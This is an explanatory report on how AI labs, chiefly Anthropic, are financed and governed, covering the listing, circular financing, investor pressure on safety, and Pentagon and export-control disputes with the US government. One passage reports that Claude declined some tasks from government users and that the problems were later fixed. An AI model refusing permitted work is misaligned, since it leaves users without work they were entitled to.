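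Anthropic's income can change much more easily than its costs. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from customers who pay by usage. Some large customers have agreed to spend a minimum amount, but others can cut back at any time. Its five largest customers supplied about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of the year, though the top five's share fell from 36% in the first quarter to 21% in the third.

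Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in a podcast early in 2026 that if a company buys compute for tenfold annual growth and gets only fivefold growth, "then you go bankrupt". Anthropic's revenue grew by about 45% between the second and third quarters, a rate that would slightly more than quadruple it over a full year. Such growth would be excellent in almost any other business, but it can be disappointing in this one. Anthropic is nowhere near bankruptcy, because it has a great deal of cash and ordered less compute than tenfold growth would have justified.

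### Public listings

Anthropic went public in November at $83 a share. The Korea Times' *Anthropic's post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* reports that the sale raised a final $93.5 billion, the most any company has raised in a listing. The total rose from the $81.3 billion first reported because the underwriters, the banks that handled the sale, used an option to buy more shares. Underwriters commonly sell about 15% more shares than the company first offers. If the price then falls below the offer price, they buy the extra shares back on the exchange, which supports the price. If the price holds up, they use the option to buy them from the company instead. Under the terms in Anthropic's prospectus, the company itself supplies the option shares and receives the money. With the new shares in the original offering, this brought Anthropic about $91.5 billion before the banks'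 fees.

Anthropic's cash at the end of June, plus the proceeds of its listing and the accompanying $26 billion private share sale, would total about $249 billion. That is nearly enough to cover the minimum payments to its three big cloud suppliers over the next decade. A year earlier, that much cash would have seemed implausible for a company with a few billion dollars of revenue.

The buyers of these shares can vote, but the founders' special share outweighs them. Anthropic also warns that its structure may prevent them from selling at a premium in a takeover. Anthropic can use the money for general corporate purposes, including equipment, salaries and day-to-day costs. Shareholders can sell on any trading day, which investors in a private lab usually can't do. If Anthropic disappoints them, they sell to someone else at a lower price and the company keeps the $91.5 billion. From a government's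 point of view, that makes this the safest money a lab can raise.

Index funds will buy some of the shares without judging the company, because they buy the shares in a published list, such as the largest companies on an exchange, in fixed proportions. Intropic, a firm that studies these purchases, estimates that index funds could buy up to 30% of Anthropic's shares by the end of the year. The offering covered only about 8% of the company's existing shares, so the estimate presumably refers to the shares available for trading. At the offer price, 30% of the shares sold in the listing would cost about $28 billion. Many people saving for a pension will therefore own a little of Anthropic without having chosen it. These purchases will bring Anthropic little or no cash, but steady demand supports the share price and makes it cheaper to raise money later. Anthropic will need that support, since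 investors were valuing the company at about 40 times its sales over the previous twelve months, and within a day of the debut the shares had fallen back close to the offer price.

Investors in SpaceX's $85.7 billion listing in June 2026 bought into rockets and a satellite internet business along with an AI lab. If the lab disappoints, SpaceX still has customers for its launches, and if the lab needs more money, the other businesses can help fund it. This makes the AI work less dependent on what investors think of AI alone, though SpaceX's shares still swung sharply in the weeks after the debut. SpaceX still needed outside money after the listing, and in October it signed an equipment lease worth about $40 billion.

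OpenAI has postponed its listing and may go public in 2027. Until then it must raise money from fairly few large private investors, who can ask for conditions that a buyer on an exchange cannot. Staying private means OpenAI doesn't have to publish its accounts or see its value change every day, though Anthropic's share price still gives OpenAI's investors a benchmark. The delay is inconvenient for early investors, because venture funds usually promise to return money to their own backers within about ten years, and a listing is the easiest way for them to sell a stake this large.

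### Circular financing

The supplier deals described above can form a loop in which a company's money comes back to it as sales. The following simplified example uses invented numbers.

1. **Supplier → lab:** $10 billion for shares in the lab.
2. **Lab → supplier:** the same $10 billion for cloud services.
3. **Lenders → leasing company:** $20 billion in loans, which the supplier guarantees.
4. **Leasing company → supplier:** the $20 billion for chips.
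5. **Customers → lab → leasing company → lenders:** fees for using the lab's models, which pay the rent on the chips and so repay the loans.

The supplier reports $30 billion of sales after the first four steps, before any customer has paid. If customers then come, the lenders get their money back and the supplier's shares in the lab may be worth a great deal. But if the lab fails after the leasing company has repaid only $5 billion, and the chips sell for $6 billion, the supplier has to pay the lenders the remaining $9 billion, and its $10 billion of shares is worthless. Besides losing a customer, it loses $19 billion on deals it had reported as $30 billion of sales.

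A supplier that invests in its own customer faces what the International Monetary Fund (IMF) calls wrong-way risk, because the investment loses value just when the supplier's expected sales disappear. *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026) reports that the IMF found 14 such transactions since 2023, with about $300 billion of equity investment and $650 billion of debt, in exchange for $1.4 trillion of future revenue commitments. For every dollar of equity, the investors received promises of nearly five dollars in future sales. Financial Express' *$650 bn in debt, $1.4 tn in future revenue* reports that about $320 billion of the debt was associated with the companies receiving the investment, including debt that investors guaranteed and debt that did not appear as ordinary borrowing in their accounts.

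Daily Tribune's *IMF* (2026) reports that in November Kristalina Georgieva, the IMF's managing director, put circular financing at slightly more than $1 trillion, about two-thirds of it in debt. She was probably counting the equity and debt that went into the deals, about $950 billion in the IMF's October review, and leaving out the purchases that the recipients promised to make. She described the total as not huge but growing rapidly. In April the IMF had considered the effect of such deals on financial stability modest. By October it listed a fall in the value of AI companies as one of three main risks to financial markets, and warned that circular deals could make such a fall worse.

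AI companies can have real paying customers even when their financing is circular. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic received $16.3 billion in revenue and spent $8.95 billion on compute, so its customers' payments could have covered the whole compute bill without money from Amazon or Google. Critics have a stronger case about the future. Anthropic's commitments of up to $807 billion are about twelve times its annual revenue at the third-quarter rate, and nobody knows whether customers will pay enough to cover them. Smaller cloud companies are a greater worry because they have more debt and lower profits, as Stan notes.

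*The AI investment race*, a BIS working paper, offers an explanation of why companies sign such deals anyway. In its model, firms compete for a few dominant positions and gain an advantage by committing money early, so each invests more than it would if it could wait to see what the technology earns. Debt and circular financing let firms commit sooner but also make a bust more likely if revenue disappoints. One firm's failure can spread to others, especially when a few companies are involved in most of the deals. The argument depends on only a few firms winning, because firms would have much less reason to rush if many of them could make money at the same time.

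Nvidia has the most visible guarantees. Horowitz, who is arguing against a government bailout of the industry, cites a maximum gross exposure of $118 billion from its latest financial disclosures. This is roughly what Nvidia would owe if every party it guaranteed failed and it recovered nothing, so the likely loss is much smaller. Nvidia made $65.3 billion in profit in its latest quarter, and at that rate it could cover the full amount in less than six months. However, its customers are most likely to default when demand for AI is weak, when Nvidia would also be selling fewer chips and earning much less. A lender with Nvidia's guarantee is therefore better protected than one who relies on a lab alone, but both depend on people continuing to pay for AI. Nvidia has also helped arrange partnerships that aim to raise more than $500 billion from other investors for AI infrastructure.

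## How do investors shape what the labs build?

Investors seldom tell a lab which model to train, and at Anthropic they lack the votes to do so. But they invest for growth, so a lab that wants more of their money needs customers who spend heavily, enough revenue from its chips to cover the cost of renting them, and some progress to report by the next funding round. These pressures sometimes make AI safer, but often they don't.

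### Building for the customers who pay

CNAS sorts the buyers of AI into four markets and considers how much safety and security each would demand. The risks include misuse, such as a criminal using a model to plan a cyberattack, and misalignment, in which a model does something its developers and users did not intend.

| Market | How a lab makes money | How much safety the buyers demand |
|---|---|---|
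| Enterprise | Subscriptions and usage fees, at high prices | A good deal, because companies answer to regulators and have lawyers and security staff |
| Consumer | Advertising, small subscriptions, shopping links | Little, because users can't easily judge the risks and bear few of the wider costs |
| Government | Contracts for office work, public services, policing and defence | The most, at least for reliability, but officials may also want the lab to remove safeguards |
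| Internal use | Faster AI research, better-targeted advertising, stock trading, drug design | Whatever the lab decides, with little outside scrutiny |

CNAS bases this ranking on dozens of confidential interviews and on reasoning about incentives, not on data about what buyers have paid for safer models. The ranking is still plausible, because a bank that lets a model move money will want to know why the model acts as it does, and its security department will watch for odd behaviour. Most industry insiders expect companies to become the most lucrative customers, so investors' desire for revenue could push labs to compete on reliability. In June 2026, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* put Anthropic ahead of OpenAI and SpaceX, largely because Anthropic had focused on business customers early.

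But a bank pays for its own safety, and has much less reason to pay for tests of whether a stranger could use the same model to design a pathogen. Companies also struggle to compare models because labs write model cards, which report a new model's test results, mainly for technical readers. And Axios reported that some companies were already looking for cheaper models, so they may be less willing to pay for extra testing.

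Consumer products earn more when people use them for longer. OpenAI has relied more on consumers for revenue than Anthropic has, and it reportedly planned an "adult mode" for ChatGPT before shelving it indefinitely in March 2026. Its video app Sora went viral but failed because the compute cost more than the app could earn. Pressure for revenue can therefore lead a lab to drop a product as well as launch one, but the decision depends on the product's margin rather than its social value.

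Labs already use their models to write code for the next models. No outside customer is there to object if that work is careless, so a government can't rely on cautious customers to keep labs careful in their internal use of AI. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as making the use of AI to improve AI the core of the company's business plan, with a warning to investors that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't get there. The plan seems to be working. According to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?*, the research group METR concluded in November 2026 that Anthropic's AI capabilities were improving at about twice the earlier rate, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI tools that help the company's researchers.

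### What a delay costs

A frontier model makes money for only a short time. CNAS describes how, within a few months, a rival releases a better model and a free open-weight model of similar quality appears. A lab that holds back a model for three months may therefore permanently lose much of the revenue the model would have earned.

Compute commitments add to the cost of delaying a release. In an example with invented numbers, a lab has finished a model that would bring in an extra $2 billion a month and require $1 billion a month of compute to run for customers. The safety team asks for three more months of testing.

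| Three-month delay (illustration) | Lab buys compute as needed | Lab has committed in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue lost | $6 billion | $6 billion |
| Compute cost avoided | $3 billion | nothing |
| **Net cash cost of the delay** | **$3 billion** | **$6 billion** |

The model is equally dangerous in both columns, but the delay costs the committed lab twice as much. Because compute was scarce in 2026, the lab could probably reduce this loss by using the idle chips for the safety tests, research or existing customers. If that work were worth half the rent, the delay would cost $4.5 billion.

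Anthropic expects to owe SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month once all the agreed capacity is running, according to Hindustan Times. Over a three-month delay, it would owe $9.3 billion. That is about 4% of the cash it had after its listing, so the delay would not threaten its survival.

The effect on its reported results would be more obvious. In the third quarter of 2026, the company made an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $16.96 billion, according to Financial Express. With 5% less revenue and the same costs, the loss would have been about $1.4 billion.

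### Showing progress before the next round

Investors often pay in stages so that they can stop if a company disappoints them. This lets a lab try things that nobody would fund in full at the start, but it also favours work with visible results. A product launch in nine months can help a lab win its next funding round, while research that might prevent an accident in three years probably can't, and even its success would be hard to see.

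*AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) cites the legal scholar Gad Weiss, who argues that venture funds could use staged payments to press a lab to give safety a lower priority. The effect would depend largely on the conditions for payment. Some of Amazon's instalments to Anthropic depend on milestones, according to *Anthropic's S-1* by Augment, a platform for trading private shares. A revenue milestone would reward an early release much more than a milestone for installed compute would.

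SoftBank made its 2025 funding of OpenAI conditional on removing the cap on investors' profits, a change to the company's structure rather than its products. OpenAI removed the cap. It had also proposed that its non-profit give up control, but it dropped that plan after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise the non-profit.

### After a listing

A listed lab has less need to please private investors, but it has to publish its results every quarter. Investors compare those results with forecasts, and a delayed model can cause a revenue shortfall within three months. Roberto Tallarita, a law professor at Harvard, told NPR that if a lab makes a safety decision that hurts its profits, its share price will fall and investors will have reason to pressure the lab.

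A listing also brings disclosure duties, which can help safety. Under US securities law, shareholders can sue a company that misled them about something important. A lab that knew a model behaved dangerously and kept quiet could expect a lawsuit if its shares fell when the news came out. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, expects the public to learn much more about Anthropic now that it is listed (Boston 25 News, *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*). But fear of lawsuits also produces a lot of defensive prose. Anthropic gave investors more than 90 pages of risks (Jarvis, 2026, *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs*), including an AI catastrophe so expensive that the company could not insure against it (International Business Times, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*). Such a warning protects the company in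 court, but a government can't learn from it how likely the catastrophe is.

Shareholders can also sue a public benefit corporation for failing to balance profit against its stated purpose. In a private company, only holders of at least 2% of the shares can sue on these grounds, which means a $40 billion stake in a company worth $2 trillion. Once a company is listed, Delaware law also lets anyone with at least $2 million of its shares sue, so many funds could do so. For Anthropic, $2 million is about 24,000 shares at the offer price.

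Investors who sue a lab's directors over a model would probably lose, whether the directors delayed it or released it. Fried and Reiter explain that a decision stands if the directors were informed, had no personal interest in it and made a choice that a sensible person could approve. People outside the company can't bring such a case, even if the model harms them.

Investors sometimes want more safety, but rules that protect a founder from shareholders who put profit first also let the founder resist these investors. For years, activist shareholders tried to raise children's safety at Meta's annual meetings, but the company resisted. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of Meta's votes, so the activists could not outvote him. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve the matter, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*.

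### What studies of other companies found

Economists have studied how listing on a stock market affects companies' research, though not at AI labs. Companies that list differ from those that stay private, so simply comparing the two groups would be misleading. *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (Bernstein, 2015) compared American companies that filed for a listing and completed it with others that filed and then withdrew. Some companies withdraw because of their own problems, so Bernstein used movements in the Nasdaq index during the two months after each filing to isolate the effect of listing. A falling market makes a company more likely to withdraw but has little to do with how good its research is.

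The companies that went public produced about as many patents as they would have if they had stayed private. But other inventors cited those patents roughly 40% less, which suggests the inventions were less original. Skilled inventors left, and those who stayed did less influential work. The companies hired new people and bought more technology from outside.

Departures are the effect most likely to recur at AI labs. NPR reports that Anthropic's 5,300 employees hold an estimated $232 billion of shares, or about $44 million each on average, so many of them can afford to leave and start a rival. A fall in originality is less certain, partly because patents are a poor measure of originality at a lab that keeps its best methods secret. Bernstein's method also measures the effect mainly for companies whose listing depended on market conditions, whereas Axios described Anthropic as one of the few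 companies that could list in any market. The fall was smaller where the chief executive also chaired the board and was harder to remove. Anthropic's founders are very hard to remove, so they should feel less pressure to choose safe, incremental research.

Plentiful money can have the opposite effect. *Investment Cycles and Startup Innovation* (Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2013) followed start-ups that received their first venture capital between 1985 and 2004. Those first funded in hot markets, when investors were making many deals, went bankrupt more often. But those that went public were worth more, held more patents and received more citations for them than listed start-ups first funded in quieter markets. Investors in hot markets had therefore taken bigger risks, rather than simply choosing worse companies.

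To test whether the money itself caused this, the economists looked at fundraising by buyout funds, which buy established companies. Pension funds often put more into buyout and venture funds at the same time, whatever the quality of the start-ups on offer. The result held. Investors can risk funding a more unusual idea when they expect that someone will fund the next round.

This fits the younger labs well. Thinking Machines, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, was soon valued at $12 billion. It fits Anthropic and OpenAI less well, because a company with hundreds of billions of dollars of compute on order is no longer a cheap experiment. The advantage of a hot market for a government is that investors pay for several approaches to AI at once, most of which may fail.

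Venture capital still funds only a narrow range of technologies. Lerner and Nanda (2020) reviewed the research in *Venture Capital's Role in Financing Innovation* and concluded that venture capital suits ideas that investors can test quickly and cheaply and that could reach a large market. Software often qualifies, while new materials and energy technologies often don't. AI qualified at first because it looked like software, but it later cost far more than venture funds could pay. The finding therefore helps explain which labs got started more than what Anthropic does now. It also suggests that an independent company working for ten years on a way to verify AI systems would struggle to find investors unless it could sell something along the way.

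Lerner and Nanda also worried that a small number of investors direct much of the money, and that venture firms had become less strict about how founders run their companies. None of these economists measured safety, so inferring less careful AI from less original patents is a guess. A lab under pressure to be less adventurous might even build safer models.

### OpenAI's board and its investors

OpenAI tried to protect its mission through its legal structure. From 2019 its non-profit board controlled the company that took investors' money, and OpenAI advised those investors to regard their stake "in the spirit of a donation". In November 2023 the board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. The directors' concerns about how fast he was turning research into products apparently played some part.

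Microsoft, which had a 49% stake in OpenAI, learned minutes beforehand that the board would dismiss Sam Altman as chief executive. It could not overrule the board, but it offered jobs to Altman and his colleagues. Other investors, led by Thrive Capital, campaigned for his return. About 700 of the 770 employees, many of whom held valuable shares, threatened to leave for Microsoft. One director argued that destroying the company "could be consistent with the board's mission". Altman returned as chief executive five days after his dismissal, and Adam D'Angelo was the only director who kept his seat. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024.

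OpenAI's board had the legal right to fire Sam Altman, but it could not make the staff stay. *Developments — Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a survey in the Harvard Law Review, takes the episode as a sign that OpenAI may already have drifted far from its original commitments. Fried and Reiter add that some of OpenAI's more safety-minded researchers later left to start competitors, so the directors may have made the company less safe by their own standards.

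Fried and Reiter draw a comparison with Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream maker. When Unilever bought it in 2000, an independent board kept the power to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 that board announced that sales through its Israeli licensee would end. Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value during the dispute that followed, and then gave the licensee everything it needed to sell the ice cream permanently. Both boards lost to people who controlled something they needed, though these are only two cases and neither board faced a clear emergency.

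On paper, OpenAI's structure since October 2025 gives its non-profit strong control over the company. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26% of the company and appoints every director. The company's charter forbids directors to consider shareholders' profits when deciding on safety and security. A foundation committee can stop the release of a model, even one that meets OpenAI's own risk limits. Investors can remove up to a third of the directors in a year if holders of two-thirds of the other shares agree, but the foundation can then choose the replacements.

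Fried and Reiter still doubt that OpenAI's directors will defy investors soon. Engineers could take an abandoned project to another company, and competitors have caught up, so the public would gain less if OpenAI alone held back. The attorneys general could intervene if the foundation neglected its mission, though they may lack the staff or political support. This assessment is fair, because the law lets the directors ignore investors but can't make anyone fund or work for the company afterwards.

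### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Around Thanksgiving 2023, soon after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, investors and customers asked Anthropic whether the same thing could happen there. They wanted assurance that the people responsible for protecting Anthropic's mission could not wreck the company. Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, told them that it couldn't happen, according to Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*.

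Anthropic's guardians are the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, who have no financial stake in it. When Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) described the plan, the trust chose one director of five and would later choose three. In Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* the company argued that its directors needed such a body to hold them accountable when their decisions would have consequences far beyond Anthropic. Since the listing, four groups have shared the power:

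| Who | What they can do |
|---|---|
| The trust | Elects three of seven directors and nominates a fourth |
| The seven founders | Cast 50.1% of the votes on ordinary shareholder matters, including the election of the other three directors |
| Public shareholders | Cast the remaining 49.9% of those votes |
| Employees other than the founders | Vote on a few special matters, mostly in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity |

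The fourth director that the trust nominates could break a tie. But Boston 25 News explains that the trust needs the consent of a board committee to appoint or remove that director, and the founders will probably control that committee. Its members include Daniela Amodei, a founder who is the company's president and the chief executive's sister, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*. The trust also has no direct power to dismiss the chief executive, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*. It would have to work through the directors.

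Each founder has one vote on how to use the special share, so four people can decide almost any ordinary shareholder question. The arrangement lasts until the founders' company has had fewer than three of them for 90 days in a row. A 450-day transition then begins, after which the special share and the employees' voting shares disappear.

Tallarita argues that founders and employees could join forces against the trustees. Suppose the trustees want to hold back an advanced model for two months of extra tests, and all the shareholders would rather release it. NPR reports that the seven founders, if unanimous, can dissolve the trust with the agreement of a majority of the voting shareholders. This threat might be enough to make the trustees give way without a vote. But requiring unanimity protects the trust, because a single founder could block its dissolution. Before the listing, a large enough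 majority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent, so power over the trust has shifted from outside investors to the founders.

In its defence, Anthropic says its founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". The company warned investors that it may delay or abandon profitable opportunities, and its founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth. Gadinis uses Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter to explain why a public benefit corporation could be useful. Twitter's directors had little choice but to accept a very high bid, whatever they thought of the bidder, whereas the board of a public benefit corporation may weigh other interests.

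The structure protects Anthropic well from a hostile bidder or an impatient fund manager, but less well from its founders' own interest in the share price. Each founder's stake is worth more than $20 billion, so a 10% fall in the share price costs each of them over $2 billion on paper. Even after the promised donations, each founder would bear over $400 million of that loss. A founder who means to give the rest to charity may also feel that a lower price is bad for the charities. A government that trusts this arrangement is mostly trusting the seven founders, though their financial interest doesn't mean they will act badly.

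### Have labs given up revenue for safety?

Labs have paused training for weeks or months at a time. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it had paused some training for two weeks after a hack involving Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that the company put a major frontier training run on hold. OpenAI kept a significant number of other jobs paused until it had moved them to more secure systems, starting with its safety research. It also told staff to stop a run if they could not rule out a serious problem within 30 minutes of an alert.

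The pause delayed revenue from a future model, but OpenAI kept selling its existing products throughout and had no public share price to fall. Investors may also have wanted it to stop, because a second break-in could have cost far more than two weeks of training. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted at the time that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was actually stopping. The pause is good evidence that a lab can interrupt its work after an alarming incident, but much weaker evidence that a lab would give up a year's lead because of a risk that had not yet materialised.

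Anthropic gave up sales more directly when it restricted its Mythos model to selected partners in April 2026, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. On 9 June it released Fable 5, a model of the same class with extra safeguards, to everyone. Customers would have paid for such a model in the meantime. Gadinis credits the agreement between the founders and the trust for the delay, but adds that they made the decision when they "felt they were leading the pack".

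In February 2026, by contrast, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the original Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to stop developing and deploying more capable models if it could not first put adequate protections in place. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) instead provides for a safety roadmap, regular risk reports and outside reviews, and includes commitments that relate to what competitors do. Anthropic (2026) presented the revision as the result of more than two years' experience with the policy. Outsiders learn more from these measures than from the old policy, but the measures are easier to keep than a promise to stop.

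Anthropic blamed its competitors for the change, not its investors. It cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. An executive said that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The company had announced a $30 billion funding round twelve days before it dropped the promise, so it was not short of money.

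Competition and investment are hard to separate, because a lab that falls behind loses customers and then finds it harder to raise money. But Semafor also reports that the head of Google DeepMind, Google's AI lab, had voiced similar doubts about slowing down alone, even though Google depends much less on outside investors. If DeepMind feels the same pressure not to slow down, replacing private investors with a more patient source of money would not remove that pressure.

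On the day of the listing, Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe, and would not bend to business pressure. Anthropic had been more cautious in its prospectus a month earlier. As Mowshowitz reads it, the company will let outside evaluators work on its premises, but considers most other measures to slow frontier development worthwhile only if the whole industry adopts them. By early December, Anthropic had been listed for only a few weeks and had not yet had to decide whether to accept a long delay and a bad quarter while a rival was ahead.

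## What power does a government have over a lab it neither owns nor funds?

A government's usual power over a supplier is that it can stop buying. This works on an arms maker that earns most of its income from the Pentagon, but government contracts make up less than 1% of Anthropic's revenue, according to its prospectus. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* reports that the Pentagon contract at the centre of the company's dispute with the government was worth $200 million. Anthropic took in about that much every 26 hours in the third quarter of 2026.

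The government's purchases mattered more when Anthropic was smaller. Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever* reports that the company's revenue was $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025. The same contract equalled a seventh of that quarter's revenue, but just over 1% of quarterly revenue a year later. The government could try to regain influence by buying more, but supplying a fifth of Anthropic's revenue would mean spending about $17 billion a year, several times what it spends on AI research.

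A government without shareholder votes in a lab has to rely on the powers it holds over companies generally. Owning shares might give it votes, an option covered in a later section.

| Power | Legal basis in the United States | What the government can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply-chain exclusion | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA), and a separate law on defence purchasing, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Remove a company's products from its own systems and from contractors' work for it | Contractors' other business is outside the ban |
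| Export controls | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | Require a licence before foreigners receive a technology, even inside the country | Published models are generally exempt |
| Priority orders | Defense Production Act of 1950 | Put its orders ahead of other customers' | A company can refuse to supply something it doesn't sell |
| Requests to test or delay a model | An executive order of June 2026, which sets up voluntary testing | Examine a model before release and ask for changes to the launch | The company may say no |

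### The disagreement over military use

Anthropic was the first frontier lab to put its models on the government's classified networks. It forbade using the models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, wanted a contract that allowed all lawful uses, but Anthropic refused.

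The Pentagon's practical argument was about reliability. Claude had declined some tasks from government users, although Anthropic later fixed these problems, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). After an Anthropic executive raised concerns about the use of Claude in an overseas military operation, the department and the contractor that supplied the software feared that Anthropic might disable it, according to the court opinion recounted in Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's Tussle With Trump Administration Faces Fresh Legal Setback*. The Pentagon also objected on principle. Emil Michael, its undersecretary for research and engineering, did not want a private company to "insert their opinions in the chain of command", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

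Dario Amodei argued in February that current models were too unreliable to control weapons on their own. He also argued that surveillance law had not kept up with AI, which can assemble scattered, individually harmless data into a detailed picture of a person's life. On this view, a promise to stay within the law would not have protected people much.

Both positions are reasonable, and a buyer and seller who disagree like this would normally end the contract. But on 27 February 2026 President Trump and Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, announced on social media that the government would remove Anthropic from its supply chain. Hegseth added that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell to the military, so if the Pentagon had enforced Hegseth's statement literally, Anthropic would have lost most of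 its compute and three of its largest investors.

The formal order of 3 March was much narrower and left Amazon free to rent its data centres to Anthropic. Hegseth found, as FASCSA requires, that Claude presented a significant supply-chain risk, that national security required its removal, and that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available. He also declared the matter urgent, which let him act without first giving Anthropic notice and a chance to respond. The department's chief information officer then ordered the removal of all Anthropic products within 180 days and forbade contractors to use them in their work for the department.

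### Two laws and two courts

The Pentagon had also designated Anthropic a risk under the separate defence purchasing law, § 3252, so the company challenged the two designations in different courts.

Section 3252 addresses the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. On 27 August Rita Lin, a federal district judge in San Francisco, ruled that it did not cover a supplier that enforced its contract in good faith. She also found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it in public. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* quotes her view that officials wanted to "make a public example out of Anthropic".

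FASCSA is worded more broadly, covering the risk that "any person" will sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise manipulate" it. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the FASCSA designation by two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Anthropic had manipulated Claude by training it to decline certain tasks, and that the company's motive did not matter. The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a defence system built on Claude might fail when needed.

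Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Because "otherwise manipulate" follows references to sabotage and malice, she thought Congress meant deceptive acts rather than a contractor's open enforcement of restrictions. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor must agree to the secretary's demands or risk being designated a threat to national security.

The judges also disagreed about why the government had acted. Lin saw the action as punishment for speech, while the majority in Washington attributed it to a failed negotiation, noting that the Pentagon had put up with Anthropic's advocacy for years and kept trying to do business with it. The two rulings can legally coexist because they concern separate designations, but their accounts of the officials' motives are hard to reconcile.

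Henderson's reading seems closer to what people usually mean by a supply-chain risk. The majority's reading is awkward because it could cover most modern software suppliers. National Law Review gives the examples of a company that can cut off customers who don't pay, which could "deny" the government access, and one that sends out updates, which could "manipulate" its product. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, warns that the ruling leaves contractors less certain of their position.

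The ban applies only to products that a contractor uses "as part of the performance of" a federal contract. It is unclear whether this includes a Claude-based accounting system that handles the contractor's invoices. Some contractors may therefore stop using Anthropic's products altogether, so a law about government purchases could also reduce Anthropic's private sales.

Anthropic's victory in California does not help these contractors. The injunction there is permanent, but National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* explains that the FASCSA order is separate and remains in force. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18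 November. Two days later, Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) said the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### The Defense Production Act

Before the designation, Hegseth had also threatened to use a different law to make Anthropic drop its restrictions. Amodei replied that the two threats contradicted each other, since the government would be calling Claude both a security risk and essential to security.

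The Defense Production Act, which Congress passed during the Korean War, lets the president require a company to accept a government order and fill it before other customers' orders. In 2020, President Trump used the Act to order General Motors to make ventilators. Another part of the Act lets the government collect information about an industry. President Biden used it in 2023 to require labs to report their largest training runs and safety test results. Trump revoked that requirement in January 2025.

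The Act would work best on a lab short of compute. If Anthropic had capacity for only ten large customers, the government could insist on being one of them and make another customer wait. The lab would still get paid, and the Act would protect it if the other customer sued over the delay.

It is much less clear that the government could use the Act to change how a model behaves. Under the Commerce Department's rules for priority orders, a company may reject an order for something it doesn't supply, or from a buyer who won't accept its regular terms of sale. Anthropic could argue that a Claude retrained to control weapons would be a new product, and that its usage policy is a regular term of sale. The government could answer that it wanted the existing product without one clause of that policy. The Pentagon chose the supply-chain designation instead, so these arguments remained hypothetical.

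A government also can't get next year's model through a priority order if the people who would build it leave. OpenAI's directors faced this problem in 2023, when most of the staff threatened to quit, and a government that took over a lab's work against its researchers' wishes could face it too. The Act's maximum penalties for wilfully refusing to obey an order are a $10,000 fine and a year in prison, and the prison term would probably worry a chief executive more.

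### Export controls and the June restrictions

The Pentagon's order affected a small part of Anthropic's sales, but the Commerce Department restricted its main product. On 12 June, three days after the public release of Fable 5, Commerce barred foreign nationals from using it and the more restricted Mythos 5, and Anthropic took both models offline for everyone. A lab that sells over the internet presumably can't check the nationality of every programmer at every customer, so it couldn't comply by blocking only foreign nationals.

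Export controls can apply inside the United States because the law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner there as an export to that person's country. The Commerce Department can also act quickly, by notifying a single company that it needs a licence without first publishing a rule for the whole industry. Congress has exempted these decisions from the usual process for challenging agencies in court, which leaves companies with mainly constitutional objections. In these respects, a lab has less protection against export controls than against a supply-chain designation.

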